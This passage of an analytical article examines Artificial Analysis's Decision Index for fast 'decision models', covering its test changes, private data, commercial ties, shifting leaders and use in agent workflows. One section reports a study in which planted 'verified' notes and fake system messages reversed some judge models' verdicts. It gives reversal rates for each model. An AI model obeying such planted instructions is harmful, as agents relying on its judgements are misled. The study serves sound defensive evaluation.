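A single list also needs a rule for weighing accuracy against cost, and that rule largely determines which system comes first. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) ranks 21 systems of both kinds on 534 decisions. It rates each system from 0 to 100 on intelligence, calibration, speed and cost, then multiplies the four ratings and takes the fourth root. The table shows three of the systems as of September.

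| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Overall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 | 15 |

Both language models beat Jev on intelligence and calibration but rank far down the list because of their cost ratings. Someone who makes few decisions, and so can ignore cost, would rank both above Jev.

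Artificial Analysis has chosen a reasonable compromise. It ranks decision models separately, but readers can switch the leaderboard to include language models, and its charts of score against cost let them judge the trade-off themselves. The separate ranking does no harm as long as people who repeat the result keep the words "among decision models".

### Versions 1, 2 and 2.1

Version 1 was still on Artificial Analysis's home page around 5 November, three days before the company released version 2. Version 2 kept three of the four old tests but gave them lower weights.

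| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 25% | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 25% | 15% |
| When2Call | 25% | 10% |
| WildGuardTest | 25% | Removed |
| AA-Paperclip | – | 30% |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | – | 15% |
| AA-Symmetry | – | 15% |
| Share of private data | 25% | 45% |
| Decision Score | Not used | Used for five tests |

WildGuardTest checks whether a model can spot harmful requests and responses. Artificial Analysis dropped it because of "high saturation", meaning most models did too well for the test to separate them. Dropping it makes sense for a ranking, but it means that a high score on version 2 doesn't measure how well a model can moderate content.

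Tests that were not in version 1 make up 60% of version 2, and Artificial Analysis revised two of the remaining three and changed how it scores them all. A model's score on one version is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other. When version 4.0 of the company's broader Intelligence Index came out, VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version. Scores fell because Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder.

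Version 2.1 of the Decision Index is a much smaller change. It keeps the same six tests and weights but revises AA-Symmetry. It was in use by 16 November, so version 2 was current for at most eight days. Le Fil IA's *Liquid AI lance d1.2 et d1.2-ultra, des modèles de décision omnimodaux* (2026) reports that Drex Max kept its score of 73. AI agents wrote that article too, so it is a weak source for an exact figure, but Liquid AI's own announcement also implies that the previous best score was 73.

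### Private tests and gaming

Developers can accidentally train a model on public test questions by collecting web pages that contain them. Keeping the test data private makes both accidental training and deliberate gaming much harder.

This protection is incomplete because Artificial Analysis can't test a model that runs only on its maker's servers without sending the questions there. The maker doesn't receive the answers, but it could save the documents, have people answer the questions and train its next model on those questions and answers. A contract could forbid this, and there is no evidence that Nace.AI or any of its competitors has done it.

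Frequent releases create a milder version of the problem. *Liquid AI d1.3-ultra* (Blanco, 2026) lists four releases from Liquid AI between 5 October and 27 November. Each time Artificial Analysis publishes scores for a new model, the model's developers learn which changes helped on which test. After several rounds, they may fit the model to quirks in the private questions without having seen the answers.

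Private data also prevents outsiders from checking whether some questions are ambiguous, whether the answer key contains mistakes, or whether the test documents resemble their own. Other leaderboards make the same trade-off and are more secretive. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run website, objects that private tests run by the maintainers account for 80% of the full score on a Hugging Face-hosted leaderboard for open copies of Jev.

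Mistakes in AA-Paperclip's answer key could explain only a small part of Drex Max's 37% failure rate. A model that answers correctly will fail any document where the key is wrong. Claude Haiku passed 92% of documents, so at most 8% can contain a mistake that Haiku didn't share, or roughly one answer in 180. This reasoning doesn't hold if Artificial Analysis used a similar language model to write the key, because Haiku might then repeat the same mistakes.

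The private facts test is somewhat more open. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of questions from AA-Omniscience, the benchmark behind it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe how the benchmark works in *AA-Omniscience*, and report that its questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics. A sceptical buyer could at least use the sample and the paper to judge whether the questions are sensible.

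### Commercial ties

Outsiders have to take nearly half of the index on trust, so it matters who pays Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it. Its customers can include companies that make AI models. In a 2025 report, it invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" as subscribers, from $3,000 a quarter. It also advertised "AI Launch Support", which offers companies performance metrics, brand assets and independent validation for a product launch.

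Some of the companies that Artificial Analysis ranks are also its partners. Artificial Analysis worked with Google DeepMind on a benchmark that it announced two days after version 2, and Google has a model on the Decision Index. For its cyber defence index, Artificial Analysis (2026) formed an alliance with Collinear AI, IBM, NVIDIA and Vercel, and uses tests that partners contribute. NVIDIA also wrote When2Call, but it isn't among the companies on the Decision Index's charts. TypeSafe designed one of the six tests and does appear on the charts.

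Nace.AI is not one of the alliance's launch partners, and Artificial Analysis mentions no payment from Nace.AI or any other ranked company in its article on version 2. Artificial Analysis seems unlikely to alter a score, because being found out would badly damage the reputation for independence that its business depends on. A more realistic concern is that regular contact with some companies influences which tests it picks. It could address this by marking which companies in each ranking are its customers.

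### The leaders after Drex Max

Drex Max held first place for eight days at most. On 16 November, Liquid AI released d1.2-ultra, which scored 75 on version 2.1, two points more than the previous best decision model. The lead then changed repeatedly.

| Date (2026) | Version | Leading decision model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November | 2 | Drex Max v1.1 | 73 |
| 16 November | 2.1 | d1.2-ultra | 75 |
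| 27 November | 2.1 | d1.3-ultra | 76 |
| 7 December | 2.1 | Snap 1.3 | 77 |

Base Labs' Bison 31B also overtook d1.2-ultra in late November. 商傳媒's *Liquid AI發表新模型d1.3-ultra 登頂第三方決策基準測試* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, gives scores of 76.43 for d1.3-ultra, 75.88 for Bison and 74.85 for d1.2-ultra. More than half of the improvement from d1.2-ultra to d1.3-ultra came from the private facts test, which has a weight of 15%. The score on that test rose from 60.80 to 66.25, adding 0.8 points to the index, about as many as separated the top three models in early November.

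The margins at the top have stayed small. On 7 December, Artificial Analysis gave Snap 1.3 a score of 77, and d1.3-ultra and Bison 76 each. Given the decimals above, Snap 1.3 may lead d1.3-ultra by as little as a tenth of a point. On the measures that ignore confidence, Snap 1.3 and d1.3-ultra both score 64 and Bison scores 63, so confidence and consistency probably decided the order again.

Snap 1.3 scored 77, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got the same score on version 2. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't show that decision models have caught up. Snap 1.3 was still far behind Claude Haiku on the document test.

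If its score is unchanged, Drex Max was no higher than fifth on 7 December, behind the three leaders and d1.2-ultra. It may still be good value, at $102 per million tasks on version 2. Snap 1.3 costs $137 and d1.3-ultra $133, about a third more, and they score three or four points higher. Bison costs $345, according to Blanco.

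## What the ranking says about use in agent workflows

A high score on the Decision Index is a good reason to try a model in an agent workflow, but it doesn't show that the model will make good decisions there. Artificial Analysis asks each question separately, supplies the material and knows the right answer. An agent gathers its own material, and each decision affects what it sees next.

### What separate questions leave out

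An agent might need 20 decisions to settle a refund request, such as which order the customer means, which rule applies and when to stop. Drex Max gets about 6.6% of decisions wrong in the index's document test. If the agent's decisions were equally hard and its mistakes independent, it would settle only 26% of requests without a mistake. The real figure could be lower, because an agent that opens the wrong order may decide everything afterwards correctly and still refund the wrong purchase. It could also be higher, because agents sometimes catch their mistakes. If the agent caught and repaired half of them, 51% of requests would end without an unrepaired mistake.

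An agent may also ask a question before it has the information needed to answer it. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, asked several models whether it would rain that day. A language model worked out what information it needed, while Jev just returned an answer. A decision model can't ask for missing facts, so developers have to make sure the input contains them.

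An "I don't know" option helps, but an agent also needs the reason the model declined. If information is missing, the agent should look for it. If the right action isn't on the list, the agent should propose others. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026), an article in the newsletter Future Shock, tested whether four decision models could distinguish these cases when given a separate option for each. All four identified missing information in all 12 cases. When only the right answer was missing, Microsoft Decision-1 and Clef Flash identified this 12 times out of 12, Perplexity's Decider 9 times and Clef 4 times.

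The Decision Score also treats all mistakes made with the same confidence as equally bad. Paying a fraudulent invoice can cost far more than holding a genuine one for a day, so an accounts department may prefer a cautious model even if it is wrong more often.

### Drex Max as a judge

Agents also read emails and web pages from strangers, who can plant instructions in them. None of the six tests covers this, but *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) does, in a study of 14 decision models as judges, which grade the output of other AI models. Three of the 14 came from Nace.AI: Drex v1.5, Drex v2.0 and Drex Max. The study used the version of Drex Max available in late October through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. This was probably the version before v1.1. Subramanian lists it at 27 billion parameters, and it accepted inputs of more than 65,000 tokens,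 enough for most contracts.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Test | Drex Max | Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (which of two answers is correct) | 83.7 | 70.1 | 84.4 | 93.1 |
| LLMBar (which answer follows the instructions) | 88.3 | 74.2 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| RewardBench 2 (best of four answers) | 87.0 | 76.2 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
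| LongRewardBench (long inputs) | 69.8 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 82.7 |

On the first three tests, Drex Max practically tied with Liquid AI's d1-ultra for the highest average among the decision models. It beat Claude Haiku by 11 to 14 points, although Haiku scores higher on the Decision Index. The two results probably differ mainly because Artificial Analysis ran Haiku at maximum effort, whereas Subramanian turned its reasoning off. Drex Max was clearly weaker than GPT-5.6 on long inputs, which agents tend to accumulate as they work.

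Drex Max was also well calibrated, with an average gap of 2.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 3.8 to 8.7 for the language models. This is good evidence that its calibration extends beyond the index's questions.

To test hostile inputs, Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer in each of 300 comparisons, claiming that someone had verified it. All the models had instructions to ignore such claims. The note reversed none of Drex Max's correct verdicts, 23% of Jev's and 49% of those from Inception's Mercury-Decide. A fake system message reversed 5% of Drex Max's verdicts. When Subramanian replaced the choice between two answers with a checklist of yes/no questions about each, the same message reversed 22%. A developer who has tested one format can't assume that another is equally safe.

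The part of the study closest to agent work used 292 finished runs by web agents, of which 92 had succeeded. Drex Max classified 88 runs as successful, but 27 of those had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 56 as successful, and only 6 of those had failed, but it missed more of the real successes. If an agent used Drex Max to judge when such tasks were finished, about three in ten of the tasks marked as done would not be. Raising the threshold above the study's 50% would reduce this share, but the model would miss more successes. All the models were poor at detecting unintended side effects.

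### How the order changes with the task

Subramanian found that two general leaderboards, neither of them the Artificial Analysis index, predicted judging accuracy well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. Both correlations are partly due to very weak models at the bottom, and the order is less reliable among the strong models. On the Jev Decision Index, one of the two leaderboards, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 scores 68.0, Drex Max 66.6 and Jev 60.2, but Decider was the worst judge of the three. Leaderboards seem much more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing from it.

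Gruber gives a more extreme example, from tests of how well decision models rank search results by relevance. The order matters because an agent often reads only the top few results. The decision model that led Artificial Analysis's index on 13 November came last of 14 when the models had to choose among all the passages in a single question, but third when they answered a separate yes/no question about each passage. That model was probably Drex Max v1.1, since Liquid AI's d1.2-ultra didn't come out until 16 November.

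Bennett compared eight decision models for the software company Arize. The leading models were similarly accurate at detecting false statements, grading AI output and choosing a tool or skill for an agent, but they differed in speed, cost and sensitivity to wording. Most of the eight flipped their answers when the question was badly worded. Bennett argues for Clef 27B, but Clef did poorly on the index's document and consistency tests. The introduction mentions new models from OpenAI, Liquid AI, Cloudflare, AWS and PostHog but none from Nace.AI, so Drex was probably not among the eight. Arize sells evaluation software, so it benefits when readers run their own tests, but it has no obvious interest in which model wins.

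Zinner compared five models, none of them from Nace.AI, and tried some of them on the real job of finding important stories in the Future Shock newsletter's queue. The newsletter's staff and software had marked 79 of 220 stories as important. Decider put 56 of these in the top half of the queue and Jev put 49 there, while two of Future Shock's existing scores put 57 and 64 there. A random order would put about 40 there. In a second test, on 169 stories, the newsletter's own scoring rules found 50 of 59 important stories and Jev found 39. The comparison probably favours the existing system because it helped produce the labels. Still, Future Shock had no reason to replace its rules, and other companies may find the same.

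Even a single model can be excellent at one decision and useless at another. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, tested Jev and an open model, Laya, on 7,283 cases covering 11 decisions that agents make. Jev's results include:

| Decision | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which of up to 50 tools to use | at least 98.8% |
| Which of 60 or more labels fits | 81% |
| Whether a passage is relevant | 61% |
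| Whether a cheap or a strong language model should handle a request | 50% |

The last figure is what a coin flip would get. Jev chose the cheap model 99.5% of the time. Li points out that some of the labels for that decision are doubtful, but an average over all 11 decisions would hide the problem. Changing the wording of the instructions and the sample of cases moved accuracy by 5 to 15 points on each decision, far more than the gap between the leaders on the index.

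Li tested decisions one at a time, as Artificial Analysis does. Zinner describes a direct test for coding, which Future Shock has not yet run. The test would give an agent tasks with checkable outcomes, let it consult a decision model when it chooses, and compare the results with and without that help.

### A two-stage workflow

A company can use both kinds of model. Suppose Drex Max answers every task and the software passes the least confident 20% to GPT-6 Luna. With the index's average figures, a million tasks would cost

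$102 + 0.2 × $1,530 = $408

and the mean time per task would be

0.275 + 0.2 × 11.34 ≈ 2.5 seconds

GPT-6 Luna alone would cost almost four times as much and take more than four times as long.

The mean time is a little misleading, because four tasks in five take about a quarter of a second and the rest take nearly 12 seconds. That is fine for sorting mail, but if an agent makes 20 such decisions in a row, only about 1% of its runs will finish without using GPT-6 Luna. The average run would take 51 seconds, compared with 5.5 for Drex Max alone. The cost is also likely to be higher than $408, since the tasks that Drex Max is unsure about are probably longer and harder than average.

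Leaving out the first model's cost overstates the savings. Li initially reported that screening requests with Jev before a language model reviewed them saved 23.9%, but the saving fell to 4.3% once the cost of Jev's tokens was included. The reviewing model was cheap, and a call to Jev cost a fifth as much as a call to that model. Drex Max costs a fifteenth as much as GPT-6 Luna, so the two-stage workflow saves money as long as fewer than 93% of tasks go on to the second stage.

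The accuracy of a two-stage workflow depends on how well the first model's confidence predicts its mistakes. Subramanian tested this with Jev and Decider as the first stage and Claude Opus 5.5 as the second, but not with Drex Max. Subramanian set each confidence threshold on 30% of the prompts and measured the results on the rest.

| First stage and test | First stage alone | Two stages | Opus alone | Passed to Opus |
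|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, LLMBar | 87.5% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 10% |
| Decider, LLMBar | 90.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 17% |
| Jev, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 60% |
| Decider, JudgeBench | 81.5% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 41% |
| Jev, RewardBench 2 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Decider, RewardBench 2 | 81.1% | 84.7% | 90.5% | 6% |

On LLMBar, the two stages together scored within a point of Opus while using Opus for a small share of the questions. On RewardBench 2, Jev's threshold was so low that no question reached Opus. The 78 questions used to set the threshold happened to be easier than the others.

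A language model can also write a reference answer, which a decision model then uses to check other answers. This raised Drex Max's accuracy on JudgeBench from 83.7% to 91.0%. The method is cheapest when many answers share one reference. Picking the best of 16 answers with a reference from GPT-5.6 and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent, compared with eight cents for having GPT-5.6 grade all 16 with reasoning.

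### Choosing a threshold on one's own cases

A company can also use a labelled sample of its own cases to choose the threshold. Suppose it labels 400 tickets and, as before, gains $1 for a right answer and loses $9 for a wrong one. The following results are invented.

| Confidence | Tickets | Right | Wrong | Gain from acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 200 | 194 | 6 | $140 |
| 90% to 95% | 60 | 51 | 9 | −$30 |
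| 80% to 90% | 60 | 45 | 15 | −$90 |
| Below 80% | 80 | 40 | 40 | −$320 |

For a well-calibrated model, the best threshold would be 90%. This model is overconfident. Only 85% of its answers in the second row are right, so the company loses money by acting on them. Raising the threshold to 95% increases the total gain from $110 to $140.

Sixty tickets is a small sample. With 9 mistakes in 60, the true accuracy in that row could plausibly be from 76% to 94%, and at the upper end the 90% threshold would be right. With 300 tickets and the same error rate, the range would narrow to 81% to 89%.

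The company should also choose the threshold on some cases and test it on others. Li set thresholds to miss 5% of the important cases in one half of the data and then applied them to the other half. For the decisions with the fewest important cases, the miss rate exceeded 10% to 17% in one split out of twenty. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026), written with Hamel Husain, recommends dividing the sample into five parts, choosing the threshold on four and measuring the results on the fifth, then repeating this until each part has been used for measurement. The article uses 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent to compare six models, none from Nace.AI.

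Saha and Husain also warn against accepting the default 50% threshold. In one of Zinner's tests, Clef Flash was the best of its group at ranking questions it had enough information to answer above those it didn't. But it scored all 120 answerable questions below 50%, so software using the default would have rejected every one.

Calibration results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for such a sample, because calibration is an average over a particular mix of questions and can change when the questions, or the standard for a right answer, change. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated overall, with some overconfidence on 20 of 22 datasets. Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared Jev's scores for search results with human judgements and found that only 66% of the results Jev scored above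 90% were relevant. When Li used Jev to choose between a cheap and a strong language model, the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy was 48 points.

Thresholds don't carry over between models either. hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) applied a rule that had worked for Jev, discarding search results that scored below 10%. With OpenAI's decision model, the rule discarded a quarter of the relevant documents in one collection.

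A correction can be simple. Lin removed much of Jev's error with a formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted on 2,257 labelled pairs of searches and results, and the formula also worked on a second set of searches. Some noise will remain after correction. When Subramanian sent Drex Max the same 50 questions twice, its answer to each question stayed the same, but its probabilities moved by up to nine points, enough to push a borderline case across a threshold.

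### Decisions without reasons

If an agent wrongly approves an invoice at 96% confidence, its developers can't see whether the model misread the amount, applied the wrong rule or was misled by a planted note. This makes mistakes hard to fix. It can also be a legal problem because some regulated decisions require a reason, as Neely (2026) argues in *TypeSafe AI Jev*. Neely concedes that a language model's written reasoning was never a faithful record of how it reached its answer, but considers it the only audit trail outsiders had.

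A company can check a model's probabilities against outcomes. A model that is right 66% of the time at 90% confidence is plainly overconfident. Lin did this check for Jev and found a large error that no written explanation would have shown. A language model's explanation can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

However, such a check describes groups of decisions and can't explain an individual one. It also needs outcomes, which companies don't always learn. A lender that rejects an application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Using a larger language model's answers instead is risky. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) points out that decision models can inherit mistakes from the larger models that developers use to train or evaluate them.

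Developers can recover some of the missing information. They can split the question of whether to approve an invoice into smaller ones, such as whether the amount is within the limit, whether the supplier is on the approved list and whether the dates match. Drex Max charges for the document only once, so the extra questions cost little. Developers can also remove parts of the input and see how the probabilities change. At the index's average cost, a hundred such variations would cost about one cent. Neither method produces the written justification that an auditor may have to file. A person or a language model would have to write it afterwards, and it would be an argument for the decision rather than a record of how Drex Max made it.
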